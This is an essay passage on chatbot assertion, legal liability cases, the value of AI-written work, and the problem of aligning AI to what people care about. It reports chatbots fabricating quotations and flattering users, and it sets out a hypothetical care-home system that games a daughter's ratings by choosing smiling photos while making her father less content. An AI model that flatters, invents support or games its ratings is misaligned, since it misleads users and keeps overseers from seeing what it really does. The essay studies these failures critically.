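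In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) accept that fine-tuning for correctness may give outputs a descriptive function, but they argue that a speaker must also be open to sanction by the people it deals with. As Williams and Bayne report it, this means that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this tracking, and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Users do judge chatbots, and developers use those judgments in training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that a lower rating is bad for the chatbot, which probably isn't conscious and probably doesn't care about anything. They compare it to a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. Pressing the button doesn't punish the thermometer, even though it cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports.

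Williams and Bayne reply that the ability to assert comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today has only a partial grasp of words, of other people's minds and of the rules about truthfulness. They call her a *proto-asserter* and think chatbots are proto-asserters too, though with different strengths and weaknesses. As evidence that chatbots have something like beliefs, they cite an experiment by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity in two models that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and vice versa.

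This is a plausible account of what chatbots can do, but it doesn't give a misled user anyone to complain to. If the toddler had actually been to the park, an adult who relied on her answer could hardly demand that she make up for it. *Beyond Bullshit* argues that a chatbot can apologize only by rote, because it lacks the capacities a real apology requires.

Löhr prefers to broaden the notion of responsibility to cover chatbots. Otherwise, he argues, we would have no language for describing what they do. That seems too strong, because we can say that ChatGPT produced a false sentence about Guinzburg's essays. Stone and Stojnić's view allows us to say so whether or not ChatGPT performed any speech act. Calling the chatbot responsible also wouldn't give it a way to put things right.

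### The company

A reputation for falsehood is bad for the company that sells the chatbot. Philip Nickel suggested in 2013 that people or companies are responsible for a machine's speech, if anyone is. He compared the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to a shop for flour. Although she does the talking, her father is the one asking for flour. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses all of them.

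The difficulty is that the father decided to ask for flour, while nobody at OpenAI decided to credit Guinzburg with a phrase about Instagram. Butlin and Viebahn also distinguish two ways of speaking for someone else. A person who reads out another's script only relays it, while a spokeswoman who chooses her own words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks. A chatbot composes too freely to be only relaying a script, and comparing it to the spokeswoman assumes that it can make assertions.

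This objection works better against general-purpose chatbots than against a company's customer service chatbot. A shop that lets software set its prices is still offering its goods at those prices, even though none of its staff chose them and the software isn't asserting anything. Similarly, a company could take responsibility for its chatbot's answers about its services before it knows what they will be.

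Löhr accepts something like this for purchases. If a customer orders chocolate from Amazon through its assistant Alexa, Amazon owes her the chocolate. But he denies that this extends to everything a more advanced assistant might say. He imagines an "Alexa 2.0" that keeps learning after the sale and comes with a warning in its manual that it will make mistakes for about a year. He thinks that if it fails to turn on the oven and dinner is cold, the owner has no complaint against Amazon, because the product is working as advertised. Much of the example's force comes from the warning and from Amazon's lack of control over what the device learns. A company that runs the model on its own computers and can correct it has less of an excuse.

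### The user

Companies often prefer to make the user responsible. In a court filing, OpenAI cited terms of use under which ChatGPT produces "draft language" and users must "take ultimate responsibility" for anything they publish. This makes sense for the son who reads a chatbot's eulogy at his mother's funeral. Sparrow and Flenady give a philosophical version of the idea. They argue that machines cannot assert anything, because only a moral agent can answer for a claim, but that a person can vouch for a machine's output and so turn it into a claim that somebody has to defend. That person may be a user, but could also be a manufacturer or a regulator.

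Sparrow and Flenady also identify the main problem, which they call the testimony gap. People often turn to a machine because they can't work out the answer themselves, so they may also be unable to check the answer it gives. If someone challenges them on it, "the machine said so" is an excuse and doesn't justify the claim. Sparrow and Flenady think a good record can partly make up for this. A competent person who has watched a system over time and found it reliable may be entitled to vouch for it without being able to explain how it works.

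But most users of a chatbot don't vouch for its answers. A traveller who asks about refunds is the audience for the reply. She may believe it, but that doesn't make her its author, just as believing a diagnosis doesn't make a patient the person who diagnosed it.

### Nobody

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people who talk to a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe in which a fictional character speaks to them. When Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to his chatbot ELIZA, he concluded that even a simple program could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at a play. If she had believed the program was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. More likely, she was typing about private matters and didn't want a colleague there.

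People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites her listeners to imagine Italy as a boot, and they learn where the town is by doing so. Mallory thinks we treat a pocket calculator in much the same way when we "ask" it for a sum and read the marks on its screen as an "answer". We can trust the result because the calculator's outputs reliably match the correct sums. Likewise, "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false, but a friend can still learn from it when to arrive.

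Mallory holds that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but someone who thinks chatbots are speakers only in a fiction doesn't have to agree. The lines of a play have their usual meanings although the actors don't assert them. Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism puts chatbots in the same category as calculators, even though chatbots seem much closer to having real linguistic abilities.

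The theory also has trouble with people who aren't pretending. Mallory concedes that someone who argues with a Twitter bot, thinking it is a person, is mistaken. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund may know that it is a machine and still want real information. Mallory can say that the customer imagines a speaker in order to get information from the machine. This may be true, but it leaves out the airline, which put the chatbot on its website for customers to use.

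### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a customer who relied on a chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare within a week. But Air Canada's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the company refused to pay.

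Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

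Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy. To reach that finding, he had to conclude that the company owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website, but Rivers saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

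The decision favours the view that the company speaks through its chatbot. It isn't strong philosophical evidence for that view, since the law can make people pay for harm without treating them as speakers, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. But negligent misrepresentation requires a statement by the defendant, so Rivers treated the chatbot's words as Air Canada's own. He didn't have to consider how freely a language model composes its replies, because Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used.

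### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT's summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl found within about 90 minutes that this was untrue and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for the company in May 2025.

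The court decided that the output had no "defamatory meaning". Under Georgia law, a statement has such a meaning only if a reader could reasonably take it to describe actual facts about the plaintiff (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025). The court wasn't claiming that the words were meaningless. When Riehl first asked about the lawsuit, ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't access the internet. He had also seen OpenAI's general warnings about errors and knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes made things up. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have believed the accusation without checking it.

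The court also ruled against Walters because he hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that it was negligent to release a system that the company knew would produce falsehoods, but the court replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The court also held that he couldn't recover damages, because he had conceded that he suffered no actual damages and he didn't qualify for any other kind.

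Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT's output isn't publication. That argument comes closest to addressing who was speaking, but the court didn't decide the case on it.

For a reader like Riehl, the ruling is fairly close to Mallory's view, because he didn't take the output as a statement of fact. It also fits the view that users are responsible for what they pass on. If Riehl had published the accusation as fact, he would have been asserting it, and ChatGPT's warnings would have made his actions harder to defend. But the ruling depends heavily on what he knew. Someone who had never seen ChatGPT invent anything might have believed the summary. Walters, whose reputation was at risk, wasn't part of the conversation. The law professor Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, warns against drawing broad lessons from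 such a weak case, but notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing this kind of lawsuit.

A later case, *Starbuck v. Google*, may test this. According to the law firm Benesch, the plaintiff sued in Delaware in October 2025 over a chatbot's false accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record.

The two rulings are compatible. Air Canada's chatbot answered a customer's question about the company's own rules, which Air Canada was in the best position to know, and Moffatt had no particular reason to doubt the answer. ChatGPT summarised a lawsuit between other people for a reader who had plenty of reason to doubt it. In both cases liability also depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care. The rulings therefore do not show that companies answer for everything their chatbots produce, or that a warning always protects them.

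### What accountability adds

Two chatbot outputs can be equally accurate and still differ in who has to check them and who bears the loss if they are wrong. Even if the chatbot's sentence about bereavement fares had described Air Canada's policy correctly, Moffatt would still have had to decide, on the day of a death, whether to rely on it and buy an expensive ticket. If the airline answers for the sentence, a customer can act without checking, because the airline has to make up for the loss if the sentence is wrong. OpenAI's warnings instead left the checking to Riehl.

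Accountability also gives people someone to ask for reasons. A chatbot will produce reasons on request, but it may make them up, as ChatGPT did with its quotations from Guinzburg's essays. A person or company that has to answer for a claim has something to lose by inventing support for it. The claim can still be false, and a carefully built system that nobody answers for may well be more accurate than a careless company that is held responsible for its mistakes.

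Accountability can affect whether a statement about what a company will do turns out to be true. Air Canada could have done what its chatbot described by giving Moffatt the refund, whereas nobody could have made the quotations in Guinzburg's conversation genuine after the fact.

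## Where does the value of an AI output come from?

A customer who asks an airline about bereavement fares wants a correct answer that the airline will honour. He has little reason to care whether a person or a program wrote it. But suppose the airline also sends him a note of condolence, and he then learns that a program wrote it. The words haven't changed, so if the note is now worth less to him, some of its value must have come from something other than the words.

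### Letters, relics and apologies

Someone looking for a cheaper ticket can use any correct answer, whatever its source. But people value some things for where they came from. A widow who has kept her husband's letters would refuse to exchange them for perfect copies. Pilgrims visit a bone because they think it came from a saint. A woman whose brother has insulted her wants an apology from him, and the same words from a neighbour would not replace it.

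Korsgaard's distinctions allow a thing to be valuable for its own sake because of its history, as Lincoln's pen may be. The philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen defended this possibility with the example of a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana. Applied to the widow's letters, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. If the letters had only instrumental value, anything that did the same job equally well would be just as good.
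2. Perfect copies would do the same job. They would contain the same news and, if nobody told her about the exchange, comfort her as much.
3. She would still have lost something, so the letters have some value beyond what they bring about.
4. The letters differ from the copies only in their history, so this further value depends on their history.

Step 3 is the most open to dispute. A sceptic can say that the widow loses nothing as long as she never finds out, and that her attachment to the originals is sentimental. The argument can't refute this, because it assumes that her attachment is reasonable. Other critics accept that she loses something but place the final value in the *fact* that her husband wrote to her, not in the paper. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think people care about such facts because they care about the object, not the other way round. This disagreement hardly matters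 for AI outputs, because a letter that no husband wrote would lack the value on either view.

AI outputs may still have final value, because they have histories too. A museum might treasure a printout of an early conversation with ELIZA, for example. Things can also acquire a history after they are made. People keep a birthday card because of who sent it, even when a stranger wrote the verse.

*Synthetic Disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025) makes a similar argument about art. It treats creation as a relation between a creator and a work, so the value of a creative product depends at least partly on how it came about. *Creative products and creative processes* notes that people stop calling a sculpture creative if they learn that wind and rain carved it. They also wouldn't call a painting creative if someone made it by flailing in the dark, even if it were a stunningly good abstract painting.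 The painting would still be good, however, which limits the argument. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity in the Age of AI*, go further and deny that creativity in general requires an agent with intentions, though they think the requirement is still relevant in some contexts.

### A maker, an audience, or both

In *The work of creation in the age of AI*, the psychologist Andrew Perfors uses "meaning" in a sense close to significance and distinguishes three cases. Someone who doodles or thinks in private is a maker without an audience, and what she does has individual meaning. AI text has an audience but no maker, and any meaning is projected by the reader. Work that has both a maker and an audience can have deep meaning.

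"Projected" is misleading if it suggests that readers can find whatever they like in the text, since they still have to read it as ordinary English. People can also find a great deal of value in something nobody made, such as a sunset, though they can't reasonably think that someone wanted them to see it.

Many AI outputs don't fit neatly into the second case. The son who used an assistant for his mother's eulogy supplied the notes, kept a sentence he liked and read it out. Perfors allows for degrees, and argues that each step between a creator and an audience changes the experience, so a long chain weakens the connection. But the length of the chain can't be the whole explanation. Hundreds of singers may have altered an old ballad, and people don't usually think it means less as a result. The singers chose which verses to keep, and the son made a similar choice.

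Writing can have a value for the writer that readers never see. Hildebrand, in *Preserving Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI*, uses the philosopher Albert Borgmann's idea that devices deliver a product while hiding, and often replacing, the practice that used to provide it. Central heating warms a family without anyone having to build a fire, and nobody learns to build one. Hildebrand worries that generative AI will do the same to writing and inquiry. If the son in the first case had spent an evening trying to find the right words for his mother, the evening might have mattered to him even if he had ended up with the same eulogy. Experiments that ask readers to rate a finished text can't measure this kind of value.

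### Sympathetic replies

Researchers can test whether the source of a text affects its value to readers by separately varying who wrote it and who readers think wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) did this in *AI can help people feel heard*. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with and received a reply from either a person or an AI system, with a label that could be true or false. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. The two effects roughly cancelled out. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people felt equally heard by AI and humans when the labels were true.

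In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people AI-written replies and varied only whether the replies were labeled as human or AI. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* reports that people found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that their "human" correspondent had used AI also gave lower ratings. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Rubin and colleagues also found that people consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. Some were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply instead of getting a chatbot's at once, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*.

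In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, from AI or from both. Compared with the AI label, the human label raised ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary) and reliability by 0.28. These effects are fairly small by a common convention, under which 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. The label made no difference to how easy people found the advice to understand.

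Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, labelled every reply truthfully and let people choose between human and AI replies. In their first study, 152 people imagined situations such as arriving to tell their father they cared about him and finding he had died in his sleep. Each time, they drew a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". Across the four studies, people picked humans 57 to 62 per cent of the time, according to *The AI Empathy Paradox*, but they rated the AI replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them. The ratings are harder to interpret than the choices, because people rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have picked AI when all they wanted was a well-phrased reply.

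### Poems, stories and pictures

In experiments on poetry, also from 2024, Porter and Machery varied both the writer and the label, as Yin and colleagues did. In one, 1,634 people tried to tell poems by famous poets from ChatGPT 3.5's imitations and were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the other, 696 people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on a seven-point scale. Those who thought AI had written all ten rated their quality 0.81 points lower than those who thought poets had, a difference of 0.51 standard deviations. Yet the AI poems scored 1.05 points higher than the poets', or 0.67 standard deviations.

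In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) has a much lower opinion of the poems. The two views can be reconciled. About 90 per cent of the participants in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most, and Porter and Machery suggest that such readers prefer AI poems because the poems are easier to understand. They are good judges of what they enjoy, but may miss what makes a difficult poem worth rereading.

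Readers also give prose lower ratings when they are told that AI wrote it. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Ratings fell even for stories by people who had won a writing competition, and by practically the same amount whether readers thought that AI had written these stories alone or that a person had written them with AI.

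Readers in all these experiments could give a low rating without losing anything. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 Americans to read a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown, and told half of them that it was by ChatGPT. Partway through, they stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus people would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text for it. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but both groups offered about 18 cents, and the times they offered differed by only 0.04 minutes. Even among the 37 per cent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label made no clear difference to what they offered.

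This is a good reason not to treat ratings as predictions of what people will buy, but it is weaker evidence that people don't really value human authorship. Someone halfway through a story wants to know what happens, and the ending satisfies that curiosity whoever wrote it. Abel and Johnson also note that their result may not apply to the decision to start reading.

In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 AI-generated paintings, each labelled at random as made by a human or by AI. People liked the paintings labelled as human-made more and found them more beautiful, more profound and worth more money. In *Will people embrace AI art?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) got the same kind of result with 60 Chinese participants and 80 paintings, reporting differences of 0.63 standard deviations for creativity and 0.92 for aesthetic value.

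Those are large effects from a small sample. De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments. The average effect was moderate for judgements about a picture's meaning, such as its profundity or the skill behind it, and small for feelings about it and for perceptions of features such as colour. Results varied widely between studies. De Rooij cautions that many of the experiments presented AI as an artist working alone, whereas real artists mostly use it as a material. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that the bias was weaker among younger people and stronger online than in laboratories and galleries.

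### Worse work, prejudice or missing care

People might value AI outputs less than human work because the outputs are worse, because people are prejudiced against AI, or because they value the care and effort they believe went into human work. Each explanation needs a different test.

| Explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The work is worse | Work by people and by AI, with no labels or the same label |
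| Readers are prejudiced | The same work with different labels, rated on qualities that a maker's care can't affect |
| Readers value care and effort | The same work with different labels, where care matters more in some cases than in others |

The first explanation can't account for the label effect, because the effect appears when the work is identical. Comparisons of different work don't support it either, at least for short pieces and ordinary readers. People rated AI's sympathetic replies and poems higher than human ones, and *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* reports that people also preferred AI images to a selection of human images. The results depend on which human work the researchers picked, and they reveal little about novels.

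The other two explanations are harder to separate because both predict lower ratings for the same work under an AI label. The small effect on perceptions of colour is good evidence of prejudice, or at least of a general dislike that spreads to everything about a picture, because a painter's care can't make the red on a screen brighter. The results for medical advice also suggest this, since the label lowered ratings of reliability as well as empathy. *Defending humankind*, which covers four experiments with 1,708 people, argues that AI art threatens the belief that creativity sets humans apart. PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* reports that in one of these experiments only people who held such beliefs strongly showed any bias. But this could support either explanation. Prejudice may lead someone to believe that only humans are creative, or she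 may believe it because she thinks creativity consists in a person expressing something.

*Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert. More than 1,500 Americans read the messages, which shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. An argument for paying student athletes is as good as its reasons, and readers seem to have judged it that way. The effect that Rubin and colleagues found came mostly from replies expressing shared feeling and care. Together, these findings suggest that many people want something specific from a human source and aren't simply averse to machines.

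Creative writing fits this explanation less well. If readers missed a person's experience behind the words, the AI label should lower ratings of first-person texts more than third-person ones, but Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference. It also seems odd that a story by a person who used AI was marked down as much as one by AI alone, since that person might have cared a great deal about it. Readers may have marked it down because they couldn't tell what the person had contributed. In every experiment where Raj and colleagues asked about authenticity, the AI label made a text seem less authentic, and this accounted statistically for the lower ratings. This fits both explanations, because readers who called a text inauthentic may have missed a connection to a writer or may just have been expressing dislike.

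Effort is separate from care, although people often take one as a sign of the other. Zhang and colleagues told participants about an invented program, SuperPainter, that supposedly took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture, and found that people rated pictures more favourably when they thought more effort had gone into them. Bellaiche and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people became less biased against a robot's art after watching a video of it at work. A slow program doesn't care about the viewer any more than a fast one does, so if slowness is enough to raise a picture's value, viewers are probably treating effort as a sign of quality rather than of care.

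### Is the loss a mistake?

Someone who finds a reply comforting and then feels cheated on learning that AI wrote it may be making a mistake. The reply has not changed, and it may have helped her see her situation more clearly. Some researchers argue that what matters about empathy is whether the recipient feels understood and cared for, and AI can offer this at any hour without tiring. On this view, a person who turns down the better reply because AI wrote it is like a patient who refuses an effective drug because a computer discovered it.

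The experiments also support this side. In Wenger and colleagues' first study, five research assistants had written the human replies in advance, to an imaginary person. A participant who chose "HUMAN" in order to connect with someone received words from a person who didn't know she existed. In Rubin and colleagues' studies, the human correspondent did not exist. But these participants were wrong only about whether they were getting what they wanted, just as a collector who buys a forgery is wrong about the painting but not necessarily wrong to prefer originals.

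The psychologist Anat Perry, one of Rubin's co-authors, has argued that people are right to discount AI empathy. Her argument, as summarised in *Why your brain doesn't trust robot hugs* (2026), is that empathy shows people where they stand in someone else's social world. If a friend answers bad news with an hour of careful sympathy, her reply is evidence that she will call next week and would help in an emergency. The same words from a chatbot are not evidence of any of this. Someone who learns that a chatbot wrote them has therefore lost information, and can reasonably value them less.

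This explains a friend's letter well but the experiments less convincingly. An anonymous stranger's sympathy predicts almost nothing about who will help next week, yet people preferred it to a chatbot's. Perry could say that they were relying on a habit that usually serves them well, but then the habit misled them here. A better explanation may be that a stranger who writes back has at least paid attention. Being heard requires a hearer, so a person who feels heard by a system that hears nobody is mistaken, even if the feeling is pleasant. This argument would fail if the system cared about the person, but there is little evidence that current systems do.

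A system's purpose also affects what a reader can reasonably feel is missing from its output. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that changes the subject when a user says he is lonely and depressed. This is a failure in a mental health app, but it may be appropriate in a mathematics tutor. Students don't expect a tutoring program's explanation of fractions to express care, so a student who values the explanation less because AI wrote it is making a mistake.

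Readers who value a text less after learning that AI wrote it are mistaken about some qualities and right about others. A reader who now finds a poem's rhythm worse is mistaken, because the rhythm is the same. If she had been moved by the thought that the poet was mourning his own brother, she is right to be less moved, because there was no mourner. Most of the experiments can't show how much of the loss in value is mistaken, because a rating of how good or how moving a text is can reflect both kinds of response.

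Suppose the aunt who wept at the funeral later finds out that an assistant drafted "She never let anyone eat alone". If her nephew pasted in the draft without reading it, she didn't hear a son describing his mother, as she had thought. If he went through ten sentences and kept this one because he remembered his mother crossing the canteen to sit with a new girl, then the aunt mostly did hear that. She can't tell which happened from the sentence, or from a label saying that AI wrote it, so she would have to ask him.

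## How can a system be made to track what people care about?

People often care about things for which they have only indirect evidence, such as whether their friends are sincere or their parents are happy. The aunt at the funeral, for example, cares whether her nephew remembered his mother when he chose the words, and she can't tell from the text. A developer who wants a system to serve such concerns has to train it on something a computer can record, such as a rating or a written rule. Value therefore has a grounding problem, as words do. Something has to connect the signal the system learns from to what people care about, which they describe in their own concepts, such as "sincere" and "happy".

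### When a rating and the thing itself come apart

The AI researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, he will rank that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If they include news footage of mass graves, he will rank that world low, but the AI may learn only that he prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

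In Wentworth's model, a person's picture of the world consists mostly of *latent variables*, which are things she infers and doesn't observe directly, such as other people's feelings. Her values are a function u(X) of these variables. Since she never observes X itself, she can report only an estimate:

E[u(X) | what she has seen].

She wants u(X) to be high, but a system that learns from her ratings receives only the estimate.

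Suppose a woman's father lives in a care home, and an AI system there sends her a photograph of him every day. She replies with her estimate of the probability that he is content. He is in fact content on 70 per cent of days. He smiles in 90 per cent of the photographs from good days and 20 per cent of those from bad days, and she knows all this from long experience. When he is smiling, her estimate is

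(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91,

and when he isn't, it is about 0.23. Her ratings average 0.70, which is exactly right.

The home then trains the system to raise her ratings. The system learns to take fifty photographs a day and send one in which he is smiling. It also schedules the photography for the hour when the staff used to play cards with him, so he is content less often.

| | Days he is content | Days she sees a smile | Her average rating |
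|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 69% | 0.70 |
| After training | 50% | 100% | 0.91 |

Her ratings were accurate until the system began to choose what evidence she saw. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, connects such cases with Goodhart's law and argues that an approximate measure of value is almost never good enough to optimise.

The home could ask her to judge the system's actions instead of the photographs. She would probably object to losing the card games, if the system told her about the loss and she foresaw its effect on her father. But Wentworth points out that people can't predict all the effects of a powerful system's actions, and may not even have the concepts to understand some of those actions, just as premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering. Watching what people do is no better, because their behaviour also depends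 on their estimates. Their behaviour also reveals nothing about how much they value the happiness of strangers whom their choices never affect.

Some values may concern things that don't exist. Someone who wants ghosts to be happy wants more than to *believe* that they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help. Wentworth concludes that the difficulty is in pointing an AI at what people value, not in the values themselves.

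Externalism about reference helps with part of the problem. The woman's word "content" refers to her father's state, not her estimate of it, just as Luke's "Peano" referred to Peano despite his false belief. So there is a fact about whether she is getting what she wants, though there may not be one when the concern is about ghosts. A language model may also have an internal state that tracks contentment, but training still rewards whatever raises the rating. For ordinary concerns like hers, the main difficulty is making the reward depend on her father's contentment when nobody can observe it directly.

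### Learning from ratings

Developers usually turn people's comparisons of replies into a training signal with a *reward model*, a second network that gives each reply a single score r. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(A) − r(B))</sup>).

If three out of four raters prefer reply A to reply B, A's score ends up about 1.1 higher than B's. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies.

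A comparison records which reply the rater preferred but not why. One rater may prefer a reply because it is accurate, another because it is polite and a third because it agrees with him, and all three preferences raise its score in the same way. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) add in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that it is very hard to trace how any one comparison affected a chatbot's answers. The comparisons also usually come from a small group of paid contractors, who follow instructions from an even smaller group of employees.

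Flattery is the best-known result. According to Stone and Stojnić, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that many chatbots praise work more when the user is invested in it, and often abandon correct answers when the user challenges them. Raters often preferred a reply that convincingly supported a mistaken user to one that disappointed them. As in the care-home problem, the ratings don't measure what the user wants to know. Amanda Guinzburg wanted to know which of her essays were strongest, but a user in her position can rate only how a reply makes her essays look.

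Fact-checking wouldn't remove the flattery, because fact-checkers treat a word like "stunning" as an opinion. Stone and Stojnić argue that extravagant praise would be objectionable even from a future system that had read the essays and found them stunning, because it encourages people to overestimate the system and use it compulsively. Guinzburg had asked only for help choosing essays, but ChatGPT also offered to write part of her letter to the agent. Stone and Stojnić see this offer as a familiar kind of manipulative design that keeps people using a product. We can't tell from one conversation why ChatGPT made the offer, but a reward based on users' immediate reactions would favour such offers if users liked them.

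Later ratings would be better evidence. If Guinzburg rated the advice after hearing from the agent, her rating would depend more on the essays and less on the compliments. This works only for things people eventually find out, and the woman may never find out how her father spent his afternoons.

### Writing the values down

Unlike a rating, a written rule can mention her father's contentment directly. OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

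Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes faithfulness to human intent as the foundation of the spec. When instructions conflict, a chain of command determines which ones apply. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what someone wants. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected, which in the care home would include the father as well as the daughter who does the rating.

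The Spec's wording still has to change what the model does. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its present models don't fully meet the new Spec and is looking for training methods that would help. The article compares the update to Constitutional AI, in which OpenAI's rival Anthropic guides its models with a written set of principles called a constitution. In the original version of that method, fine-tuning still uses comparisons between possible replies, but a language model, instead of a person, makes them in light of the principles.

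Broad principles also leave a lot to interpretation. Klingefjord and colleagues gave Claude 2.1, a model from 2023, a conversation with a parent whose son didn't want to take his Ritalin, and asked it to pick the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn. When the parent felt overwhelmed, it picked one about encouraging "life, liberty, and personal security", which gives little guidance on what to say about Ritalin. Newer models are much better at working out what a vague instruction requires, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, has a similar complaint about the new Model Spec. He thinks many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. He otherwise considers it much like the old Spec, which he thought was solid.

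Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a single vague word such as "wise" might be enough if a model had already learned what wisdom requires in each situation. But they object that nobody could then find out which values the model was applying, or whether those values were the best available or only average.

### Moral graphs

One proposal is to ask people for something more specific than a rating or a slogan. It follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want a place that is open and that is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

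Moral Graph Elicitation begins with an interview in which a chatbot based on GPT-4 asks a participant how ChatGPT should reply to a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks about a choice the participant has made and what they paid attention to when making it. It then writes a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Two participants might both say they value honesty but have different cards. One card about honesty lists doubts about a claim that come from the limits of one's methods, while another lists bodily sensations that show whether one fully endorses what one is saying.

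The next step is to compare the values. One value is *wiser* than another in a given context if a person who learns to choose by the first no longer needs the second, for example because the first makes clear what was important about the second. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If a majority say yes, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.

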